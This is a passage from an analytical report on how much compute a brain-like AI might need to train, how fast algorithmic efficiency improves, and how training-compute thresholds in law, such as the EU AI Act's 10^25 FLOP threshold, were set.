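Cotra thought so little compute could be enough only if the model were much smaller than she expected, at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, and got a learning signal every one to ten seconds. Byrnes replies that her expectations come from deep neural networks, while he is assuming a fundamentally different algorithm. Cotra also argued that companies would already have done such a training run if it worked. Byrnes answers that they couldn't have, because nobody has the algorithm.

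That answer is sound, but it makes his position very hard to test, because no failure of existing methods can count against it.

Cotra's main reason for the factor of 1,000 was that AI models already used far more data than a person gets. Byrnes thinks a brain-like algorithm would need about as much data as a brain. Cotra also relied on Paul Christiano's comparison of human technology with nature, which covered operation as well as manufacturing. Christiano found that artificial devices typically take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts.

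Byrnes considers this double counting. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer, so his figure already includes the inefficiency of using a computer instead of neurons. Byrnes illustrates the mistake with electricity. On the hardware he had in mind in 2021, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying that by another 1,000 because artificial devices are generally inefficient would give 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice.

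He goes further and argues that the factor should be well below 1. A computer that simulates every neuron has a factor of 1 by definition, and programmers who understood the algorithm could do much better. For example, some circuits of neurons produce a rhythm by sending a wave of activity around a loop. To simulate a loop of 30 neurons, a computer has to track every cell and connection, but a programmer who only needs the rhythm can write a sine function in one line. Chips also carry out successive steps about ten million times faster than neurons do, which allows shortcuts a brain can't use. Byrnes expects the factor to fall below 1 only after people have spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

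The double-counting objection deals with only part of Cotra's factor of 1,000. The compute in an upbringing is the brain's speed multiplied by the length of its experience, and Carlsmith's conversion covers only the speed. Most of that factor was for extra experience, which Byrnes removes by assuming that engineers have the brain's algorithm. Cotra estimated the compute needed with the methods of 2020, while Byrnes estimated the compute needed after a breakthrough. His 2 × 10^22 FLOP is a fiftieth of her figure for one upbringing and a fifty-thousandth of her figure after multiplying by 1,000.

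### Twenty years or several hundred million

Byrnes also compares the compute needed to train a system with the compute needed to run it for a year. Turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. He reports that Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million".

The human ratio is simply a number of years, because the brain works at about the same rate whether it is growing up or doing a job. The ratio for a transformer is higher for two reasons. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running, and the training text is much longer than anything the model would read or write in a year at human speed. At four tokens a second, a year comes to about 1.3 × 10^8 tokens. The ratio is then:

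- for GPT-3, trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens: about 7,000
- for a transformer with 10^14 parameters, trained on the 2 × 10^15 tokens that the Chinchilla rule recommends: about 50 million

So a ratio in the hundreds of millions applies to enormous hypothetical models, but GPT-3 differed from people by a factor of about 350.

Byrnes has no firm explanation for the gap. He sees some truth in Carl Shulman's idea that animals don't live long enough to fully train a brain of their size. But he doubts this is the main reason, partly because people's skills tend to plateau, which would be odd if their brains still had millions of years of useful learning left.

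The ratio of 20 assumes that an artificial learner would mature after about as much experience as a person, so it isn't separate evidence that training could take little compute. If the assumption is right, though, almost anyone who can run the system could also train it. A chip that runs it at human speed could train it from scratch in 20 years.

### Checking the figures against each other

Twenty years is a long time to wait, and Byrnes expects training to be much faster. His figures for this don't quite fit together. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so his 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take:

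2 × 10^22 ÷ (8.3 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^8 seconds, or 7.6 years

That assumes peak speed without a break, and at 40% utilisation it would take 19 years. Yet in a footnote to the 2025 essay, Byrnes writes that training on a single consumer chip might take "many months".

He adds that he actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. These would take 23 days in 16-bit arithmetic at peak speed, or 58 days at 40% utilisation. Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times. The essay's main text predicts "a couple weeks", which is possible only with 8-bit numbers and near-peak speed.

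The table converts each of his statements into a total. The nine months, two weeks and utilisation rates are assumptions, because he leaves those details open.

| Statement | Implied training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A thousandth of GPT-4's compute | 2 × 10^22 |
| Many months on one RTX 4090 (nine months at peak speed) | 2 × 10^21 |
| A couple of weeks on ten H100s (16-bit, 40% utilisation) | 5 × 10^21 |
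| 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s, his upper figure for the brain | 6 × 10^22 |
| 20 years at 10^13 FLOP/s, his lower figure | 6 × 10^21 |
| 20 years at 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, after dividing by 100 for better programming | 6 × 10^19 to 6 × 10^20 |

The figure of 2 × 10^22 matches 20 years at about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is between his two figures for the brain. Training on one gaming chip within a year requires a total about ten times lower. Spread over 20 years, that is below even his lower figure for the brain. One chip is therefore enough only if programmers achieve at least part of the hundredfold saving, which he doesn't justify. Ten H100s for a month or two is a better reading of his position, and a small company could easily afford that too.

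### Fitting a childhood into two weeks

A two-week training run would be about 500 times faster than a 20-year upbringing. Byrnes assumes a speed-up of more than 100 because chips work faster than neurons, many copies can learn in parallel, and the system would waste less time than people, who sleep and daydream. To support the last point, he notes that the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults. A speed-up of exactly 100 would give a run of about ten weeks.

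In 2021, he estimated how long training would take on existing hardware. DeepMind trained AlphaStar with 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so the same chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 140 days. At that rate, the learner would get about 80 seconds of experience per second of real time. This estimate assumes that a brain-like algorithm can be split among chips as easily as AlphaStar's.

A comparison by the research group AI Impacts, based on how fast computers move data around, suggested that the supercomputers of 2015 weren't quite able to simulate a brain even at normal speed. Byrnes replies that the test behind this comparison sends data between random points, while most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would never leave their chip. He estimates that this would reduce the traffic between chips about a thousandfold,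 though he says that he is no expert on parallel computing and that some of his inputs are shaky.

Learning in parallel may be harder. Five hundred children who have each lived for two weeks don't together know what one adult knows, because much of what people learn depends on what they learned before. Ordinary neural networks avoid part of this problem by processing many examples at once and combining the resulting changes into one set of parameters. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm could be trained this way. If it could, that would also ease the memory problem that Cannell raised.

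The supply of experience could be another limit. A learner that had to spend tens of thousands of hours practising with a real robot or talking to real people couldn't learn much faster than real time. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual worlds to provide nearly all the experience, with a little real-world practice at the end. People who grew up in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, and he thinks a learner trained in virtual worlds would likewise adapt to the real one.

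He guesses that developers would need only one or two full-length runs, since he believes OpenAI trained the full GPT-3 only once. They would also need many smaller experiments, which his estimates of training compute don't include.

### Greenblatt: large and inefficient versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote a long comment on the 2025 essay. His main objection is that people will build worse versions of a new kind of AI before they build a good one. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. A compact algorithm can still take years to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research.

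Greenblatt describes a possible intermediate stage in which a system needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. This multiple is Cotra's inefficiency factor, treated here as something researchers would gradually reduce. If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, training such a system would take 10^27 FLOP, about as much as the largest training runs of 2026.

He also thinks developers would mix the new method with imitation. People don't imitate on the scale that language models do, but a brain-like system might improve if it also did 10^26 FLOP of imitation on the best available data. It would then become useful earlier and at a larger scale.

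Byrnes doubts that this would help. Training a language model on a text makes it more likely to produce the same words in the same context. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat the words would get in the way of her understanding them. Greenblatt replies that language models learn more than repetition, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other things. Models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning have also succeeded, which suggests that the two can work together, though it doesn't show that they would in a brain-like algorithm.

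Byrnes and Greenblatt draw different lessons from the board game Go. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled person and little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt looks at how much compute it took to go from skilled to far beyond. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program, rose from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. After allowing for ways a single run can mislead, he estimates that ten times as much compute moved such programs up by two to four standard deviations of human playing ability. By that estimate, going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

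For more general AI he expects slower gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, which would raise Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP to about 8 × 10^26. So 2 × 10^22 FLOP could be enough to reach a skilled human level, while a strongly superhuman system would still need a large data centre. However, the calculation applies one rate over a very wide range, and Byrnes expects much of the gain to come from improvements in the algorithm instead.

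Another commenter points out that evolution found the brain's algorithm through small changes that mostly had to be useful on their own. If the algorithm consists of perhaps 20 separate innovations, researchers who have found only some of them might have a version that is weak or needs far more compute. A third commenter replies that inventors developed the steam engine in working stages, but engineers who copied a finished one part by part might find that it didn't run until they added the last part.

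Byrnes thinks a partial version of a brain-like system would do nothing that language models can't already do, so few people would notice it. He expects that once it did something impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. Neuroscientists have published perhaps 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he thinks researchers would quickly find whatever was missing in them.

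Greenblatt's objection seems stronger for the first systems than for later ones. Byrnes applies his low figures to an algorithm that people have had time to improve. His list of ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more begins with the possibility that researchers miss an important principle that saves a lot of compute, and make up for it with scale. But a first version could also appear on a small cluster, where most experiments take place, and Byrnes thinks a university group with a promising algorithm might improve it on the machines it already had.

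### Cannell: about as much compute as GPT-4

Cannell shares Byrnes's view that the brain has one general and fairly simple learning algorithm. But in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argues that AI researchers have already found most of it, and that intelligence now depends mainly on training compute. He thinks humans developed language because their larger brains and longer childhoods together gave them about ten times as much training as other primates. He predicts that AGI will need roughly GPT-4's training compute, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

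The two are closer on how much computation the brain does. Cannell puts a 30-year upbringing at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, and the low end is only five times Byrnes's 2 × 10^22. They disagree more about memory. Cannell estimates that the brain also moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes during those 30 years, while a graphics chip can fetch only one byte for every several hundred operations. At the RTX 4090's 10^12 bytes a second, moving 10^23 bytes would take more than 3,000 years. Byrnes understands him to mean that training would require about 1,000 chips and still take three years. As with running a brain, these figures apply only to a program that closely copies the brain's structure.

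GPT-4 was not the system Cannell predicted. He thought it knew far more facts than any person but still lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The largest training runs of 2026 use about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. Their success supports his view that familiar methods keep improving with scale, but it doesn't show that a different method would need as much compute.

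*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) is a more direct rebuttal. It mainly argues that most known ways of learning from less data, such as planning, replaying old experience and generating new examples, use more compute. A system that did all this for language, physics and social life would take a lot of compute to train. It concludes that the compute needed to train an AGI is unlikely to be within three orders of magnitude of what the best consumer graphics chip provides.

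The rebuttal gives no total in FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at peak speed for a year performs 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so three orders of magnitude more would be about 3 × 10^24. That is a serious objection to training on one chip, but it is only three times the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing. In the comments, Byrnes says that his estimate comes mainly from how much computation the brain seems to do, and only slightly from how little data it needs. The rebuttal therefore mostly does not address his main reason.

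### Whether language models will stall

Byrnes thinks a new kind of AI will arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years, and that language models won't reach superintelligence before then. In 2025 he wrote that they never would, whatever developers added to them. He argued that because they learn by imitation, their natural limit is existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how they could get far past it.

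The same essay used the Riemann hypothesis as an analogy. Nobody had proved this mathematical conjecture since it was proposed in 1859, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes argued that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution, so the brain's algorithm might be simple even though companies had spent billions without finding it.

The example is now out of date. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, but that its attempt had raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the whole hypothesis.

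The analogy still holds, since a very old problem did turn out to be solvable. But current AI can clearly go beyond existing human knowledge. The proof also weakens another of Byrnes's predictions, that language models would help in the search for a new learning algorithm only as search engines and programming libraries do. AI that can help settle a 167-year-old problem might well contribute more than that. Researchers can also get fairly quick feedback on a proposed learning algorithm by training small models with it.

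Byrnes had already refined his position before the proof. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers adds much less to a language model than imitation does. Even if reinforcement learning took half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. For example, imitation might raise a model's chance of solving a problem from practically zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning might then raise it to 90%. Some studies have found that models without this reinforcement learning can often solve the same problems if they get up to 1,000 attempts. Byrnes warns that these studies used older, open models. But another study reported that reinforcement learning produced solutions that the original model never found.

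In the comments he says that mathematicians could often quickly understand the mathematical results AI had achieved by then, using ideas they already had. He contrasts this with the 200 years it took people to build up modern number theory, and with AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of accumulated knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He still believes that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, but admits he finds it hard to say which real tasks this will stop the models from doing.

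A single famous proof doesn't settle whether AI could build a whole field from nothing. But a claimed limit is weak support for a forecast if its proponent can't name tasks that AI would fail because of it. His 2025 essay proposed a more concrete test, which was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

None of this changes the estimate of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A learning algorithm that needs less compute could exist whether or not language models stop improving. If they keep improving, they may reach human-level ability before such an algorithm is found, and they may also be what finds it.

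### What brain-inspired systems have achieved

The best evidence for Byrnes's estimate would be a brain-inspired system that learned a wide range of things with little compute. The systems that come closest use model-based reinforcement learning, which means they learn from simulated outcomes. Byrnes thinks the brain does this too.

DreamerV3, published in 2023, used one learning method with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, and matched or beat programs that specialised in them. It was the first program to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of easier lessons. Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, but needed the matching mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what it could about how a player's actions change the game. However, the Dreamer programs and EfficientZero V2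 all learned within individual games and simulations, and none learned to hold a conversation or do scientific work.

Some skills need surprisingly small networks. Byrnes estimates that a program like AlphaZero can play superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has about a billion synapses. Christiano has suggested that science might also need less brainpower than people assume, though he considers this very uncertain. AlphaZero still needed tens of millions of practice games, so a small network can still take a lot of compute to train.

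Waymo and Tesla have used related methods on a much larger scale for driving. Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles inside a learned model of the world, and Tesla trains its own in a similar way, inside a model built from its cars' videos. Both depend on data centres and far more driving data than any person gets.

Other researchers have tried to copy the way neurons might learn. In predictive coding, for example, each layer of a network predicts the activity of another, and the network learns from the errors. Such methods often require extra networks or many runs of the network before each update. Neurons work with slow, noisy and mostly local signals, and a learning rule that suits these limits has no obvious advantage on a chip. Copying the brain's learning rule directly may therefore not save compute, but Byrnes is looking for the larger algorithm that such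 a rule would be part of.

He expects that algorithm to look unimpressive until shortly before it works, so the lack of a general brain-inspired system doesn't count against his view. Someone who thinks no such algorithm exists would also expect there to be no such system. Greenblatt's view is easier to test because it predicts that a compute-intensive and only partly successful version will appear on a large cluster well before anyone can train a good one on ten chips.

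## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Developers keep reducing the compute an ability takes by improving existing methods, without needing a new kind of learning algorithm. The earlier comparison between Cotra's anchors and the models of 2026 assumed that these improvements triple training efficiency every year, which is a fair summary for the largest language models up to 2023. In small training runs, efficiency has less than doubled each year. Developers who follow an existing model may be able to match it a year later with 1/16 to 1/60 of the compute.

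### A fixed level of performance

Researchers measure how fast the compute requirement falls by fixing a level of performance, such as a certain loss or test score, and tracking the least training compute that reaches it. If the first model to reach some score used 10^24 FLOP, and two years later another reached it with 10^23, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes to it.

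The standard historical estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and token counts for more in later years. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year that most writers round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 1.8- to 5.3-fold fall each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

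*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the total gain over the period as about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. It also mentions Whitfill, who argued in 2025 that the true total may be about ten times smaller, which would lower the rate to about 2-fold a year. Models with newer methods also tended to use more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

### Gains that grow with scale

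*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers took a small transformer with modern features, such as its rule for updating parameters and its method of encoding word order, and swapped these features for older ones, one at a time. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

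The improvements also overlapped. The separate savings, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the team measured a total saving of only 7.9-fold. Published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as mixtures of experts, suggested less than another factor of ten. Small models had therefore gained less than 100-fold, leaving a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

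Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a lower loss, which takes more compute for both, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to 2017 compute levels gives a factor of about 77. At 2023 levels, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold, and the Chinchilla correction reduces it another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could reconstruct. The other features the team tested at different sizes, all introduced after 2017, helped about equally at every size.

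The largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The reconstructed total is also below 22,000, though above what Whitfill's correction would leave. The comparison at small sizes is more reliable, and it shows that no single rate of progress applies to all training runs.

Measured efficiency can keep rising without new inventions if an architecture's advantage grows with compute. Suppose a new architecture is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10^20 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^25 FLOP, it is 320 times as efficient. If the largest training runs grow from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP over seven years, a researcher who tracks them will record a further 32-fold gain, or about 1.6-fold a year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year. A university group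 that trains at 10^20 FLOP throughout will see only the initial tenfold gain.

This is why "3 times a year" is misleading for small runs. A gain of less than 100-fold from 2012 to 2023 is at most 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability takes at least five and a half years to fall tenfold, compared with two and a half years at the rate implied by a 22,000-fold gain.

The distortion is smaller when a company compares each new model with its methods of a year earlier. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP, a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tested the new methods at its 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, it might have found a 2.5-fold gain. The two gains are close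 because the new methods' advantage grows with compute, and compute grew only threefold between the two models.

### Better text and a cheaper GPT-2

Gundlach's team left better training data out of their total because published estimates of its effect, of up to threefold, were too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026) tested this effect directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a typical open recipe for building a model and a typical public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss isn't a fair measure when the training text varies, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

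Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

Patel and Han doubt that data quality matters as much for large models as for small ones. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose the text carefully, but a very large one may be able to learn from a lot of mediocre text without harm. They also think efficiency is a poor measure of what the newer recipes achieved. Larger networks tend to become unstable in training or run out of memory, and much of the research went into preventing this. Such work may save no compute on a small run, but large runs would be impossible without it.

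In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Steven Byrnes breaks this progress down further. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer, have increased training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year. He counts better data separately. Another category is optimisation for particular hardware, which lets chips do the same arithmetic in less time. FlashAttention, for example, made some training jobs three times as fast. These gains can't keep compounding, because no chip can exceed 100% utilisation. He also lists methods for handling long passages of text, whose effect he can't quantify, and changes such as reinforcement learning that give models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for old ones.

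Byrnes accepts the finding by Gundlach's team and therefore regards the eight-month halving time as mostly an artefact. He also rejects a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year in 2025. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, its chip utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% until engineers bring it back up. Calling that recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would be a mistake if the new chips already count as extra compute. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has access to internal results that outsiders can't check.

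As a test of his breakdown, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy trained it in three hours on eight H100s for $73, whereas he estimates that GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, and Byrnes suggests how it might divide up:

- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
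- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from optimisations
- 8-fold from better data

He chose these factors to fit the total, so the example shows only that his account is plausible.

The 600-fold figure also measures a fall in cost rather than compute. Cheaper hardware and most optimisations don't change the number of operations, so Byrnes's other two factors imply that training compute fell about 40-fold. The hardware formula gives a similar answer. Eight H100s working for three hours at 40% utilisation perform about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, and GPT-2 took 1.9 × 10^21, 55 times as much. A 40-fold to 55-fold fall over seven years is 1.7-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which is close to Patel and Han's result at about the same scale and well below 3-fold a year.

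### Catching up with an existing model

Some measurements point to much faster progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, looks at how quickly developers catch up with an ability that some model already has. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model had.

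Along the median line, the compute needed for a given ability fell 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. An average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines fell 57-fold a year, which the author rounds to 60. Rates for individual lines ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

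A commenter objected that the result depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The commenter thought their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with far less. The author repeated the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell to 44. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable, because removing so little data had changed the average so much.

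This measure has other problems. Developers may increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and some test questions end up in the training data. Many of the later models also reason at length before they answer, so part of the compute has moved from training to use. The commenter still expected fast progress on this measure. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the commenter predicted that within a year another model would match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction.

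Rates like these can be correct even if learning algorithms improve slowly. The MIRI analysis includes training after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues left out. Later developers also know that the ability is possible, and they can distil it from models that already have it. As with DistilBERT, the student's training compute excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A rate of 16 or 60 times a year therefore describes how fast an ability spreads once a model has it. It is weak evidence of how fast the compute falls for someone who starts from random parameters and has no earlier model to learn from.

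### OpenAI's loss record

All these measurements rely on public models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the company's internal data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 after pretraining alone, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. According to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and newer models have gone below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

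*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Ajeya Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

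This does not mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster. A lower loss can come from more compute, better methods or both, and OpenAI doesn't publish the compute used for its recent models. The scaling law that Kaplan's team found in 2020 gives a rough estimate of the effect of compute alone. If loss is proportional to compute^-0.05, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much compute. The largest runs of 2026 use about 50 times as much as GPT-4 did, so compute could account for the whole improvement. But the estimate is very sensitive to the exponent, which comes from small models and ordinary web text. An exponent of 0.04 would give a factor of 90, and 0.06 would give 20.

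The timing suggests that both causes mattered. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then fell steeply. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up and began to use compute that had been available for some time. That would bend the curve sharply even if the rate of invention hadn't suddenly increased. The account fits the public facts well, though gw doesn't claim to know that it is true.

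Part of the bend may also come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The test sample is also small. Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster fall in 2026 in that curve too, though it is less clear.

General measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no matching bend. One reason may be that loss misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss after pretraining. Yet o3 scored 149 for capability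 and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for loss and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would account for better pretraining methods. But models at a given loss also become more capable over time. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the capability scores of open-weight reasoning models at a given loss rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

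Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that companies under a limit on pretraining perplexity would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. A company that later broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could advance very quickly.

### How long a tenfold fall takes

If the compute for an ability falls by the same factor every year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

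years = 1 ÷ log10(annual factor)

The last column of the table starts with an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today and applies each rate for three years.

| Measurement | Annual factor | Tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms alone (Byrnes) | 1.3 | 8.8 years | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-2 to nanochat, in FLOP | 1.8 | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
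| Catching up, median (MIRI) | 16 | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Catching up, weighted average (MIRI) | 60 | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a forecast. Its 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP is a fortieth of the compute used to train GPT-2, and eight H100s can perform it in about four hours. The MIRI data cover little more than two years, and less than one year for many of the scores, so they can't show how long that rate lasts. The top two rows probably understate progress at 10^25 FLOP, because they leave out gains that appear only in large training runs.

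For abilities near the frontier, a reasonable estimate is that the compute needed by a developer who works independently falls by a factor of 3 each year. A compute threshold set to match a given ability would then be about ten times too high after two years. Where developers can learn from the outputs of existing models, it could be ten times too high in less than a year.

### Why the trend can't predict a new learning method

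Each of these rates describes a series of improvements to existing methods. A researcher in 2016 who had carefully measured progress in LSTMs could not have used that trend to predict the transformer, which turned out to matter more than everything else Gundlach's team examined. Even after the transformer was invented, small experiments would have understated its value, because its advantage grew with scale. Nobody can tell in advance whether a new method will help more at large scale or at small scale.

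The rates show how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has reached it. Applying them also requires a starting figure, and nobody has trained a brain-like system that could provide one.

Byrnes thinks such a system would improve faster than language models have. He argues that it wouldn't depend on carefully chosen text, so improving it wouldn't require the slow work of collecting better data, and that it would need so little compute that researchers could test ideas quickly. He also believes that people who work on one approach soon get close to the best efficiency it allows, and he takes the modest gains in learning algorithms since 2018 as support for this, though he admits that the analogy is weak evidence. Greenblatt expects large, inefficient versions to come first, which implies a longer period of improvement. The history of language models is little help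 in choosing between these views if the new method works on different principles.

Gradual progress could also bring the requirement down to Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the first system to match human experts took 10^27 FLOP to train, reaching that figure would require a 50,000-fold reduction. That would take about ten years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 18 years at the yearly factor of 1.8 measured for small models. A new learning method could achieve the same reduction in a single step.

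## Compute thresholds in law: how they were set and what they count

Most compute thresholds in law, above which a developer has legal duties, are 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers seem to have chosen both figures by looking at the largest models of 2023. No official explanation ties either figure to an estimate of how much compute a dangerous or generally capable model would need.

### The rules as of December 2026

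The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its test results or how many businesses use it. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later.

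The Commission uses a lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. In guidelines published in July 2025, it set this threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. A program that only plays chess or transcribes speech doesn't count, however much compute was used to train it. Developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data.

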